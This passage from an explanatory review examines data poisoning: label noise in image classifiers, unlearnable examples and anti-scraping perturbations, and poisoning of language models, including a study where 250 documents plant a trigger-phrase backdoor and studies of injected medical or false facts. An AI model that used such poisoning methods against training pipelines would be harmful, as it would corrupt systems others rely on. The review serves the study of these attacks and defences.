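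This robustness depends on the errors being unsystematic. A poisoner can choose examples whose gradients point the same way, so that averaging over a larger batch doesn't cancel them out. Rolnick and colleagues stress that they studied only non-adversarial noise.

Larger networks are not always safer. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes language models trained on text into which random tokens (word fragments) had been inserted. The noise was most disruptive when its tokens came from a set of only five. With this noise, training failed more often in larger models than in smaller ones. At a noise ratio of 5%, it failed in 15% of runs with a 35-layer model.

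### Networks can memorize wrong labels

A linear model has to move the boundary it uses for every input to fit a wrong label, while a large network has enough parameters to fit that label separately. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one. A network with 1.6 million weights fitted all 50,000 random labels, although its test accuracy was no better than guessing. The paper also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d features, which is only about 103,000 weights for CIFAR-10.

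Memorized labels still affect predictions on new images. When Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the training labels, the networks fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share randomized.

*Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) shows that such errors can be concentrated in the group whose labels were changed. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10, after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects, which changed 3% of all labels. The network never received a "cat" label, but once it had fitted every training label, it misclassified roughly 30% of the cats in the test set, while other animals were largely unaffected.

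Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to their test error as a noisy dataset grows:

- **Benign:** the error approaches the lowest possible value.
- **Tempered:** it settles above that value but below the error of random guessing.
- **Catastrophic:** it approaches the error of random guessing.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers illustrate the first two. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong at random, in a two-class problem where neighbouring examples truly belong to the same class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest example is wrong 20% of the time, however much data it has, so it is tempered. A majority vote among the 15 nearest is wrong about 0.4% of the time, because eight or more of those labels would have to be wrong. More data would not lower that rate, so this classifier is also tempered. If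 the number of neighbours voting grows with the dataset, the error approaches zero and the method becomes benign.

Mallinar and colleagues found that networks can show either tempered or benign overfitting, depending on how long they train. Networks trained until they fit every label were tempered, and their test error rose roughly one point for each point of label noise, while networks stopped early were close to benign. The datasets were moderate in size at most, so it is unclear how well this holds for much larger ones. The number of input features may also matter. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves, for a simple data distribution, that overfitting gradually changes from tempered to benign as the number of features grows.

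### Why stopping early helps

Networks tend to learn the correct labels before they memorize the wrong ones, a pattern described in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Razavian and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 after randomly flipping 40% of the labels. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it predicted the wrong labels they had been given.

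The sizes of the gradients explain why training switches from learning the correct labels to fitting the wrong ones. Suppose there are two classes, 20% of the labels are wrong, and the network starts by giving each class a probability of 50%. Each example's gradient then has a size of 0.5, so the correct labels contribute 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the wrong ones 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Once the network gives the true class a probability of 95%, the correct labels contribute only 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the wrong ones 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so training mostly fits the errors from then on.

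Liu and colleagues proved that early learning also happens in a linear model with nearly as many features as examples. It therefore can't by itself explain why deep networks resist poisoning better than linear models do.

Large datasets may be safer partly because the more images there are, the longer memorizing false labels takes relative to learning true ones. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured how many passes through the data a network needs to fit 95% of its training labels. They found that the number followed the formula a + b/n, where n is the number of images, a was about 10 for true labels and 35 for random ones, and b was roughly 75,000 for both. The formula gives 34 passes for true labels and 59 for random ones with 3,125 images, and 12 and 36 with 50,000. Random labels therefore take 1.7 times as many passes as true ones on the small dataset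 and three times as many on the large one, which leaves more room to stop training after the network has learned the true labels but before it memorizes the random ones. However, Attri and Guth trained on entirely true or entirely random labels, so a mixture might behave differently.

### Why memorization is not a complete defence

These findings suggest a rough limit on attacks that add ordinary images with wrong labels. Suppose an attacker adds 1,500 mislabelled cats (3%) to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The training set then has 6,500 cats, 23% of them mislabelled. A network that memorizes every label would misclassify about 23% of the test cats, or 2.3% of all test images. A network that follows the majority because its training stopped early would misclassify almost none. The attacker could outnumber the correct labels only in a recognizable group of fewer than 1,500 original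 images, which is less than 3% of the data. In each case, accuracy would drop by at most about 3 points.

Gradient Canceling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points with the same budget. Its poisoned images had pixel values outside the normal range, but on MNIST, a version clipped to that range still lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by almost twice the budget. The poison must therefore damage predictions on many images that it does not closely resemble. Local memorization protects a network much better from wrong labels than from an attacker who can also design the features.

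### A fixed share or a fixed number

A real attacker can probably contribute only a limited number of examples, rather than a fixed percentage of the dataset. A thousand poisoned images are 2% of CIFAR-10, 0.08% of ImageNet and 0.0001% of a billion images scraped from the web. A large dataset therefore protects its owner by diluting what any one outsider can add. To poison 3% of ImageNet, an attacker would have to get more than 38,000 images accepted.

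Dilution cannot explain the small accuracy losses in most published experiments, because they keep the percentage of poisoned data fixed. The attacks that weakened on larger sets of the digits 1 and 7 also used a fixed percentage, so something else must have weakened them.

When the percentage of random errors is fixed, more data helps, because the errors have the same effect as shrinking the dataset. A formula in *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) equates a 3% flip rate in a two-class problem with losing 12% of the data, which hardly matters if the dataset was already larger than necessary. But *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) predicts that extra data stops reducing the harm if the corrupted share grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

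Lu and colleagues also tested whether networks resist poisoning because the attacker has to leave the clean images in place. They let Gradient Canceling replace randomly chosen training images instead of only adding new ones. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the accuracy drop increased only from 9.55 to 9.62 points. An attacker who removed the most informative images might do better, but would need access to the victim's database.

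### Training is hard to predict

Non-convex training may also protect networks by making the effect of poison unpredictable. Attri and Guth trained 20 copies of a network on the same random labels, starting from different random weights. All the copies agreed on the training images. On new images they made confident predictions that differed from copy to copy, whereas copies trained on true labels mostly agreed. An attacker who studies how a wrong label affects one network's predictions on new images may therefore learn little about how it would affect another's.

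Older attacks also rely on crude approximations of training. Some compute gradients through only a few training steps. Gradient matching treats the victim model's weights as fixed at their clean values, but they start to change as soon as the model trains on the poison. It also matches only the direction of the harmful gradient, not its size, so training isn't guaranteed to end at a particular bad model.

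But unpredictability cannot be the main reason these attacks did so little damage, because they were also much weaker than Gradient Canceling on logistic regression, whose training is predictable. Gradient Canceling did the most damage to deep networks too, without predicting the course of training. It is designed only to make the bad model a point where training could settle.

Lu and colleagues started every retrained network from the same random seed, so their experiments do not show how much the damage varies between seeds. If they also used that seed to train the clean model that they edited to make the target, the poisoned network started from the same point as the target, which would have favoured the attack. A victim who picks a different seed might lose less.

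### Augmentation, regularization and filtering

Developers often train on randomly cropped or recoloured copies of each image, which is called augmentation, and penalize large weights. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, and adding random cropping and a weight penalty raised its test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. These methods do not stop a network from memorizing. When Zhang and colleagues gave ImageNet random labels, a larger network still fitted about 90% of them with its usual regularization switched on.

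Augmentation seems to limit where the memorized labels do harm. According to *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), networks trained with augmentation on completely random labels still learn useful features, and fit the labels only in their very last layers. Other methods prevent memorization. Liu and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards a network for staying close to the predictions it made before it began to fit the label errors.

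Protection against wrong labels is of limited use against Gradient Canceling, which alters the images and leaves their labels unchanged. Lu and colleagues tested it against MaxUp, a form of augmentation that trains on the worst of several randomly perturbed copies of each image. For the convolutional network on MNIST, MaxUp recovered only 0.16 of the 9.55 points lost. Filtering worked better. Removing the most influential training examples recovered 0.98 points, and Sever, which looks for unusual gradients, recovered 4.00. MNIST's digits are a limited test of augmentation, since developers rely on it more for photographs.

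### An intrinsic barrier or weak attacks?

Lu and colleagues asked in 2023 whether poisoning has so little effect because the attacks are badly optimized or because networks have some intrinsic barrier against it.

Many deep networks have tolerated random errors across many datasets, which is evidence for a barrier. The reachability thresholds also suggest one, since an attacker would need about as much poisoned data as clean data, or more, to make a deep network's training settle at even a moderately bad model. Larger poisoning budgets also did little additional damage, but the target models were only 20 to 25 points less accurate than the clean ones, so there was little room for more.

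One explanation is that the attacks have been weak, and the evidence for it is how quickly the results have changed. At a poisoning budget of 3%, Gradient Canceling did about a hundred times as much damage to the convolutional network on MNIST as the back-gradient attack of 2017. The network and the data were the same, so the earlier losses were small because the attack was weak, not because the network could lose no more. Lu and colleagues conclude that existing attacks are "under-optimized".

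The thresholds do not contradict this, because each one rules out only one exact set of weights. As Lu and colleagues point out, poisoning succeeds if it produces any model that is inaccurate enough, so a real barrier would have to rule out all such models.

Known guarantees are too loose to show how much damage the worst possible attack could do. One defence that Lu and colleagues tested takes a vote among 3,000 separately trained convolutional networks. It was 93% accurate on clean MNIST data, and at a poisoning budget of 0.8% its accuracy provably cannot fall below about 50%. The Gradient Canceling attack lowered its accuracy by about 1.5 points, so the worst possible loss could be anywhere between 1.5 and 43 points. An undefended network has no such guarantee.

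The evidence favours different explanations for different attacks. Robustness to small numbers of random wrong labels appears to be a real property of large networks trained on plenty of data. Older optimized attacks cause tiny losses mostly because the attacks are weak. It is still unknown whether losses have a limit somewhere above the present 6 to 14 points.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one network on increasingly large parts of ImageNet, with a fixed poisoning budget and normal pixel values. At each size, they would run several different attacks with increasing computing time and retrain the victim from many random seeds. If the damage kept rising with computing time, the attacks would still be the limiting factor. If different attacks all levelled off at the same small amount of damage, a barrier would become more likely. The attacks could still share a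 flaw, so researchers would also need to run them on problems small enough to solve exactly and compare them with the best possible attack.

A second comparison would test unpredictability directly. Researchers could give one attacker the victim's random seed and the order of its training data, and withhold both from another attacker with the same budget. The difference in damage would show how much the randomness of training protects the model.

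## What changes when the attacker can alter every training example?

Some papers report that imperceptible changes to training images reduce a deep network's accuracy almost to chance, whereas the strongest injected poison lowers such networks' accuracy by at most about 14 points at a budget of 3%. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.77% to 19.93% by slightly changing each of the 50,000 training images, without adding any images or changing any labels.

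When an attacker only adds images, the poisoned share λ stays below 1. An attacker who alters every image leaves no clean ones, so λ is exactly 1. The difference matters for the condition under which training can settle at chosen weights, g + εh = 0, where g is the average gradient on clean examples and h the average on poisoned ones. Dividing by 1 + ε gives

(1 − λ)g + λh = 0

When every training example is altered (λ = 1), no clean examples contribute to the gradient, so the poison no longer has to cancel their effect. Training can converge to any weights that fit the altered images, however badly those weights classify clean ones. The attacker's main constraint is the limit on how much each image can be changed.

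The same noise has almost no effect when the attacker can only add images. When Lu and colleagues added images carrying Huang and colleagues' noise at a budget of 3%, ResNet-18 lost 0.19 points of accuracy, about as much as it lost to label flips. They also adapted their own injection attack, TGDA, to alter the whole training set, with no explicit limit on the size of the changes. Accuracy fell to 16.65%, and the attack took 1.8 hours instead of 162. A network's resistance to injected poison therefore depends heavily on the clean images that remain.

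### Making images easier or harder to learn

Most of these experiments limit the change to each pixel value to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. Huang and colleagues used this freedom to make images easier to learn. If noise lets a network classify an image correctly, the image's loss and gradient are close to zero, and training learns little from the picture itself. They compute this error-minimizing noise as follows:

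1. Train a network for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Hold the network fixed and adjust each image's noise in small steps that lower the loss, cutting back any change larger than 8.
3. Repeat until the network makes almost no errors on the altered images.

The noise also worked against three network types other than the one used to generate it, reducing their accuracy to between 19% and 29%. A version that adds the same pattern to every image in a class lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 16.42%.

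Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite. They trained a network on clean data, then changed each training image in 250 steps to raise that network's loss, and kept the correct label. Attackers normally use such images, called adversarial examples, to fool models that are already trained. A second version changed all images of a given class to move the network's predictions towards another chosen class. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

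| Change to every training image | Largest change to a pixel value | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 8 | 90.52% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 8 | 19.85% |
| Adversarial | 4 | 40.14% |
| Adversarial, towards a chosen class | 4 | 23.79% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 6.25% |
| Adversarial, towards a chosen class | 8 | 7.25% |

An accuracy of 6.25% is worse than guessing, which would give 10%. The method also works on the full ImageNet dataset, where changes of at most 4 towards a chosen class cut accuracy from 66.56% to 3.57%.

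Fowl and colleagues explain the result as hidden mislabelling. A dog photograph altered towards "cat" contains faint features that networks associate with cats, but its label is still "dog". A network trained on many such images learns to associate those features with "dog", so it misclassifies real cats. When the researchers relabelled the altered images with the classes the original network predicted for them, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

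Huang and colleagues had concluded that adversarial examples do not work as poison when each image gets its own noise. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) attributes their disagreement with Fowl and colleagues to the number of steps, since Huang and colleagues used 20 and Fowl and colleagues used 250.

### The shortcut explanation

Noise that makes images easier to learn and noise that makes them harder both ruin the network. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that both kinds of noise are almost linearly separable, which means that a weighted sum of pixel values is nearly enough to identify the class. They took the perturbations alone, gave each one the label of its image, and fitted a linear model to them. The model classified between 91.5% and 100% of the perturbations correctly, depending on the attack, but only 49.9% of clean images.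 A network can use the perturbations as a shortcut to fit its training labels without learning what the objects look like, but clean test images do not contain this shortcut.

A faint pattern can be a strong signal because it adds up over many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each one shifts by 8/255 in the direction of a class pattern, the sum of the values, with signs chosen to match the pattern, changes by about 96. If the original values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, that sum would have a standard deviation of about 14. Real pixels are correlated, so the shift stands out less for some patterns.

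To test whether a shortcut is enough, Yu and colleagues made noise without using any images or training any network. For each class, they drew random points around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, expanded each coordinate into an 8 × 8-pixel patch, and scaled the result down. This took less than three seconds for CIFAR-10, while the other two methods took about an hour. The noise lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54%. Without the patches, accuracy stayed high, probably because random cropping and flipping during training broke up the pattern. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also keeps computation low by using only linear classifiers to construct unlearnable data.

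But perturbations can work without being linearly separable. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) examined autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule computes each pixel's noise from neighbouring pixels. A linear model correctly classified only 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images, yet the noise still reduced a network to guessing. Convolutional networks respond readily to local patterns, so this noise may still be a shortcut for them, though not a linear one. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) proposes an explanation based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

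Networks can also learn useful features from unlearnable data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze the features of poisoned networks and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 69.99% after adversarial poisoning but only 39.56% after error-minimizing noise, compared with 35.97% using the features of an untrained network. The result undermines any claim that networks learn nothing useful from the altered images, but it is of little practical use to a scraper, who could get higher accuracy by training a whole network on the same 5,000 clean images.

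### When some images stay clean

Yu and colleagues altered a random share of CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 on the mixture and, for comparison, on the clean part alone. The last row repeats the results for a fully altered training set.

| Altered share, λ | Budget, ε | Clean part alone | With error-minimizing images | With adversarial images | With synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
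| 50% | 100% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 400% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 86.3% |
| 90% | 900% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| 100% | No limit | – | 19.93% | 6.25% | 13.54% |

With nine altered images for every clean one, accuracy was still about 85%. The 10-point loss came mainly from the shortage of clean images, since training on the clean images alone gave slightly lower accuracy. The collapse happens somewhere between 90% and 100% altered images. The shortcut explanation fits this pattern, because the noise cannot help the network classify the clean training images, so it has to learn real features to fit them.

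Clean images preserve accuracy only on the classes they belong to. In another test, Yu and colleagues added error-minimizing noise to every training image in five of the ten classes. The network correctly classified 93.8% of test images from the untouched classes but only 3.1% from the altered ones, for an overall accuracy of about 48%. Altering a random half of the training images had left overall accuracy at 92.8%. With one altered class (λ = 10%), accuracy on that class was 2.4%, and overall accuracy fell by about 9 points. As with label flips, concentrated changes do much more damage than scattered ones, but here the attacker needs access to every image in the targeted class.

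### What other training methods recover

The most reliable countermeasure in the early studies was adversarial training. At every step, the trainer changes each image, within a set limit, to raise the current network's loss, then trains on the result. A network that correctly classifies everything within 8 units of a poisoned image must also correctly classify the clean original, because the original lies within that distance. Most simpler methods recovered much less accuracy on CIFAR-10.

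| Countermeasure | Kind of poison | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Adversarial, towards a chosen class | 83.01% |
| Clipping gradients and adding noise to them | Adversarial, towards a chosen class | 24.61% |
| Blending pairs of images and labels (Mixup) | Adversarial, towards a chosen class | 15.86% |
| Blurring | Adversarial, towards a chosen class | 11.94% |
| Adversarial training | Error-minimizing, slightly larger changes | 79% |
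| Best of four kinds of augmentation | Error-minimizing | 58.51% |

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so a scraper who used it on large photographs would lose a lot of accuracy.

Transformations that need much less compute work about as well on CIFAR-10. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) converts the training images to greyscale or compresses them as JPEG files, and restores accuracy to 81.73% on average across 12 poisoning methods. Greyscale removes noise that consists of colour differences, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, so the better choice depends on the noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recover the pattern by training a linear model on the altered images, then subtract from every image the part that lies along the model's weight vectors.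 This works against linearly separable patterns shared by a whole class.

Designers of unlearnable data have tried to anticipate such methods. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) computes noise that keeps the loss low even when adversarial training perturbs the images to raise it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could still train models that learned from these images by changing the settings of adversarial training, but they found no method that restored the accuracy of training on clean data.

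Both sides were still developing new methods in 2026. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) proposes perturbations meant to be more durable, and *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) proposes ones meant to work across different training methods. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) proposes a new countermeasure. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) identifies pretraining as another weakness of unlearnable examples. A pre-trained network starts with useful features, so it may depend less on the shortcut.

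### Unlearnable data as protection against scraping

An outsider can rarely alter a victim's entire dataset, but the people who publish the data can. A social media platform, for example, could alter every photograph before displaying it, so that companies gain nothing from training on photographs they scrape without consent.

Protection also has a lower standard for success than sabotage. It succeeds if the protected images do not improve the scraper's model, even if the model remains accurate. In the mixture with 80% altered images, adding those 40,000 images raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points over training on the clean images alone, while clean versions of them would have raised it by about 8 points.

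Huang and colleagues tested the idea on face recognition, with 50 protected people among 10,575. The trained model recognized 16% of new, unaltered photographs of the protected people and 86% of everyone else's. Fowl and colleagues later reduced the figure for protected people to 8%. The model still learned general facial features from the unprotected people, and performed well at deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, including photographs of protected people.

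Publishers may also want authorized users to know that a dataset contains poison. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, imagine a company that releases altered driving videos and gives approved laboratories a secret key. The key is a list of numbers, and its dot product with an image is reliably higher if the image carries the watermark. For an image with d values and a watermark that changes q of them by up to a fraction s of the full range, their theorem gives at least a 90% chance of ranking a watermarked image above a clean one when

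q > √(6d)/s

The 6 is rounded for this level of confidence. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and s = 8/255, q is about 30,000 of the 150,528 values. If the publisher designs the watermark and the poison together, about 6,100 are enough. A CIFAR-10 image has too few values for either guarantee at this strength. Zhu and colleagues also prove that a suitable watermark barely weakens the poison, but they do not prove that the poison will withstand every training method.

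Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that this kind of protection fails because a perturbation cannot change once someone has scraped the photograph, while the scraper can wait for better models and apply them to the old photographs. To keep protecting the photograph, the perturbation would have to work against every future model.

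They tested this argument on Fawkes, which has been downloaded more than 500,000 times, and LowKey. Both tools add adversarial perturbations to photographs before users post them. Against an ordinary recognition model, the tools raised the error rate for a protected user from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then ran other people's photographs through the tools and fine-tuned the model on the results, which brought the protected user's error rate down to no higher than the average user's.

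Waiting for new recognition models also worked. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a model published in March 2021. LowKey failed against a model based on OpenAI's CLIP, which came out in the same month as LowKey. Updating the tool did not restore protection for people whose older photographs were already online. The improved version of Fawkes could completely fool one model, but that model's error rate was only 6% when half of a user's pictures had the original perturbation and half had the improved one. A single unaltered photograph also greatly weakened the protection.

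Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did not test error-minimizing noise, but greyscale conversion and JPEG compression later succeeded against it, which supports their argument. The argument is strongest for faces, which change slowly, so a scraper can use an old photograph for many years. A company whose dataset loses its commercial value quickly might accept a few years of protection, or just making training more expensive.

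A mathematical guarantee could not cover all future learners either, because people can still recognize the objects in the altered images, so the information needed to learn from them is still there. Any proof, including those sought in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024), has to restrict the models or training methods it covers, and someone who scrapes the images can use others.

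## Can indiscriminate poisoning degrade a large language model?

A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. After this pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for generating good answers. An attacker could corrupt the data at any of these stages.

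A language model has no single accuracy score, so researchers look for two signs of overall degradation: a higher loss on ordinary text and lower scores across tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that fails only when a prompt contains a particular phrase has a backdoor and may perform as well as before on other prompts.

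In published experiments, small shares of bad pretraining text have hardly affected a model's overall quality. Larger shares have done more harm, and so have errors in the much smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining.

### Why 250 documents are enough for a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to output gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 documents were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the training data.

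The attack was designed to change the model's behaviour only when the trigger is present, and the result gives no reason to expect that 250 documents could degrade a model overall. The trigger phrase is absent from the clean text, so no clean example counteracts the poison's effect on how the model responds to it. In the cancellation condition g + εh = 0, a target model that differs from the clean one only in its response to the trigger has a clean gradient g close to zero, so a tiny budget can be enough. A target model that is worse on ordinary text has a large g, because the gradients from billions of clean examples oppose the change.

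If the 250 documents contained gibberish without a trigger, and the largest model produced gibberish at the same rate as in its training data, about one output token in 620,000 would be gibberish. The loss on ordinary text would rise by roughly 0.0000016. To raise the gibberish to 1% of the output, the attacker would need about 1.6 million documents of the same length, or twice as many if the developer doubled the amount of clean text.

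Popular accounts often omit this distinction. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) introduces the subject by stating that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model, without mentioning a trigger.

### Random and low-quality text

*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) measured damage that appears without a trigger. The researchers pretrained copies of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on web text in which random tokens made up 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Average accuracy on four text-classification tests was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

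Their explanation is that random sequences never occur in clean text, so the model can recognize them from the preceding tokens and learn to predict them separately. A model can learn several languages from one dataset for the same reason. The noise still takes up some training time and capacity, but it does not teach the model anything false about ordinary sentences.

The effect depends on the kind of noise. When Ru and colleagues drew 5% of the tokens from a narrow part of the vocabulary, the loss on clean text was lower than with 5% uniform noise, but classification accuracy fell by 1.4 points. That drop disappeared when they replaced the linear classifier on top of the model with a small neural network.

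Low-quality human writing is harder to separate from good text than random tokens are. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, a finished model with 8 billion parameters, on mixtures of "junk" and better tweets. They defined junk either as short, popular tweets or as tweets that another model classified as superficial or attention-seeking. The table gives scores out of 100 on grade-school science questions and on tests of finding and combining information in long texts.

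| Junk share of the added text | Science, popular tweets | Long texts, popular tweets | Science, superficial tweets | Long texts, superficial tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

When the junk was superficial tweets, nearly all the damage came between 80% and 100% junk, much as unlearnable images ruin a classifier only when almost no clean images remain. When it was popular tweets, the harm was clear at 50% junk. Some of the loss came from training on any tweets, since the model's score on the science questions fell from 77.2 to 72.1 after training on the mixture without popular junk.

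The popular-tweet datasets contained only about 1.2 million tokens each, so a small amount of text can do considerable harm if it makes up most of the last data a model is trained on. Further training on clean text and example answers only partly restored the original scores. An outsider would find this hard to exploit because it requires supplying most of the data for a whole training stage.

None of these experiments used text optimized to do damage. They show that language models tolerate carelessly produced bad data, but they are weaker evidence of how the models would hold up against a skilled attacker. For image classifiers, tolerance of random errors was a poor predictor of how much damage the strongest attacks could do.

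### False statements

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters on text containing medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions increased by 4.8%. The poisoned models scored as well as clean models on standard tests, including medical ones, so the attack harmed answers on the chosen topics without measurably reducing general ability.

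To make a model wrong about everything, an attacker would have to teach it a huge number of falsehoods, and each one takes many documents. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 40 false facts. The belief rate, which measures how far the model accepted the facts, was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. At 100 documents each, a million unrelated falsehoods would take 100 million documents, and the model might still reject most of the falsehoods.

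In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a few false facts cause wider damage. They further trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained comparison copies on the same text with the true capitals. This is close to label flipping, because only the answer differs. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct tests.

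They then tested one 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its score was 4.39 points lower than before the false training, but the copy trained on true statements had lost almost as much. The falsehoods therefore accounted for only 0.31 points, which is within the range of chance. In a second experiment, with false statements about the spleen, the score fell by 8.0 points, of which the falsehoods accounted for 0.2. Most of the loss came from narrow extra training, whether the statements were true or not, but without the truthful copy for comparison, all of it would have looked like an effect of the poison.

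The damage did spread within the subject of capitals. Tian and Rizoiu applied a fixed rule to the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. Training Gemma 2 9B on false capitals lowered the share of correct picks from 88% to 62% but raised picks of the false capital by only 10 points. The other new errors were cities never presented as that country's capital in training.

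Whether errors follow a pattern also matters. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave it 59%, although smaller models showed no such preference. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, models of every size gave the correct solution slightly less than 50%, partly because the false solutions were shorter.

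Random errors therefore cancel out to some extent, as they do in image classifiers, while consistent errors generally do not. But Krestnikov's models were trained on as many wrong solutions as right ones. If consistent errors made up only 1% of the solutions to a problem, a model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would still assign the correct solution a 99% probability.

### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

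In reinforcement learning for mathematics or coding, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a program scores them against a reference answer or a set of tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. In this setting, the closest counterpart to a flipped label is a wrong reference answer.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. With probability p, they reversed all the test results for a group of answers, so that failing programs earned the rewards of passing ones. This reverses the direction of that group's update, so the average update is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. Random flips shrink the difference between two classifiers' error rates by the same factor.

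At p = 20%, the model's average score was within one point of the 89 out of 100 it reached with correct rewards. At 30% it was about two points lower, and from 40% upward it dropped substantially. Some of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing the results of individual answers at a rate of 10% did more harm than reversing whole groups at the same rate, although most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

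Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged earlier findings that a model could learn mathematics well even when every reference answer was wrong. They found that at least 16% of these "wrong" answers were correct. When trained only on the remaining wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8 to 10 points lower than when trained on clean data. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format, so much of the damage was a missed improvement rather than a loss of existing ability. Using random numbers as reference answers did more harm, leaving the model worse than it was before training.

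The two papers' results are closer than their titles suggest. With 10% errors, accuracy fell by about 1.5 points in Zhu and Kang's experiments and 0.6 in Plesner and colleagues'. One difference is that Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up in training, whereas a wrong reference answer repeats the same error every time.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis, suggests why that could matter. Let J be the chance that a correct answer earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. Noise mainly slows learning when J is positive, but training makes wrong answers more common when J is negative. If rewards are reversed at random with probability p, J is 1 − 2p for every problem, which is positive when p is below 50%. If a problem's reference answer is wrong, a correct answer never earns the reward, so J is negative for that problem even if the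 other references are right.

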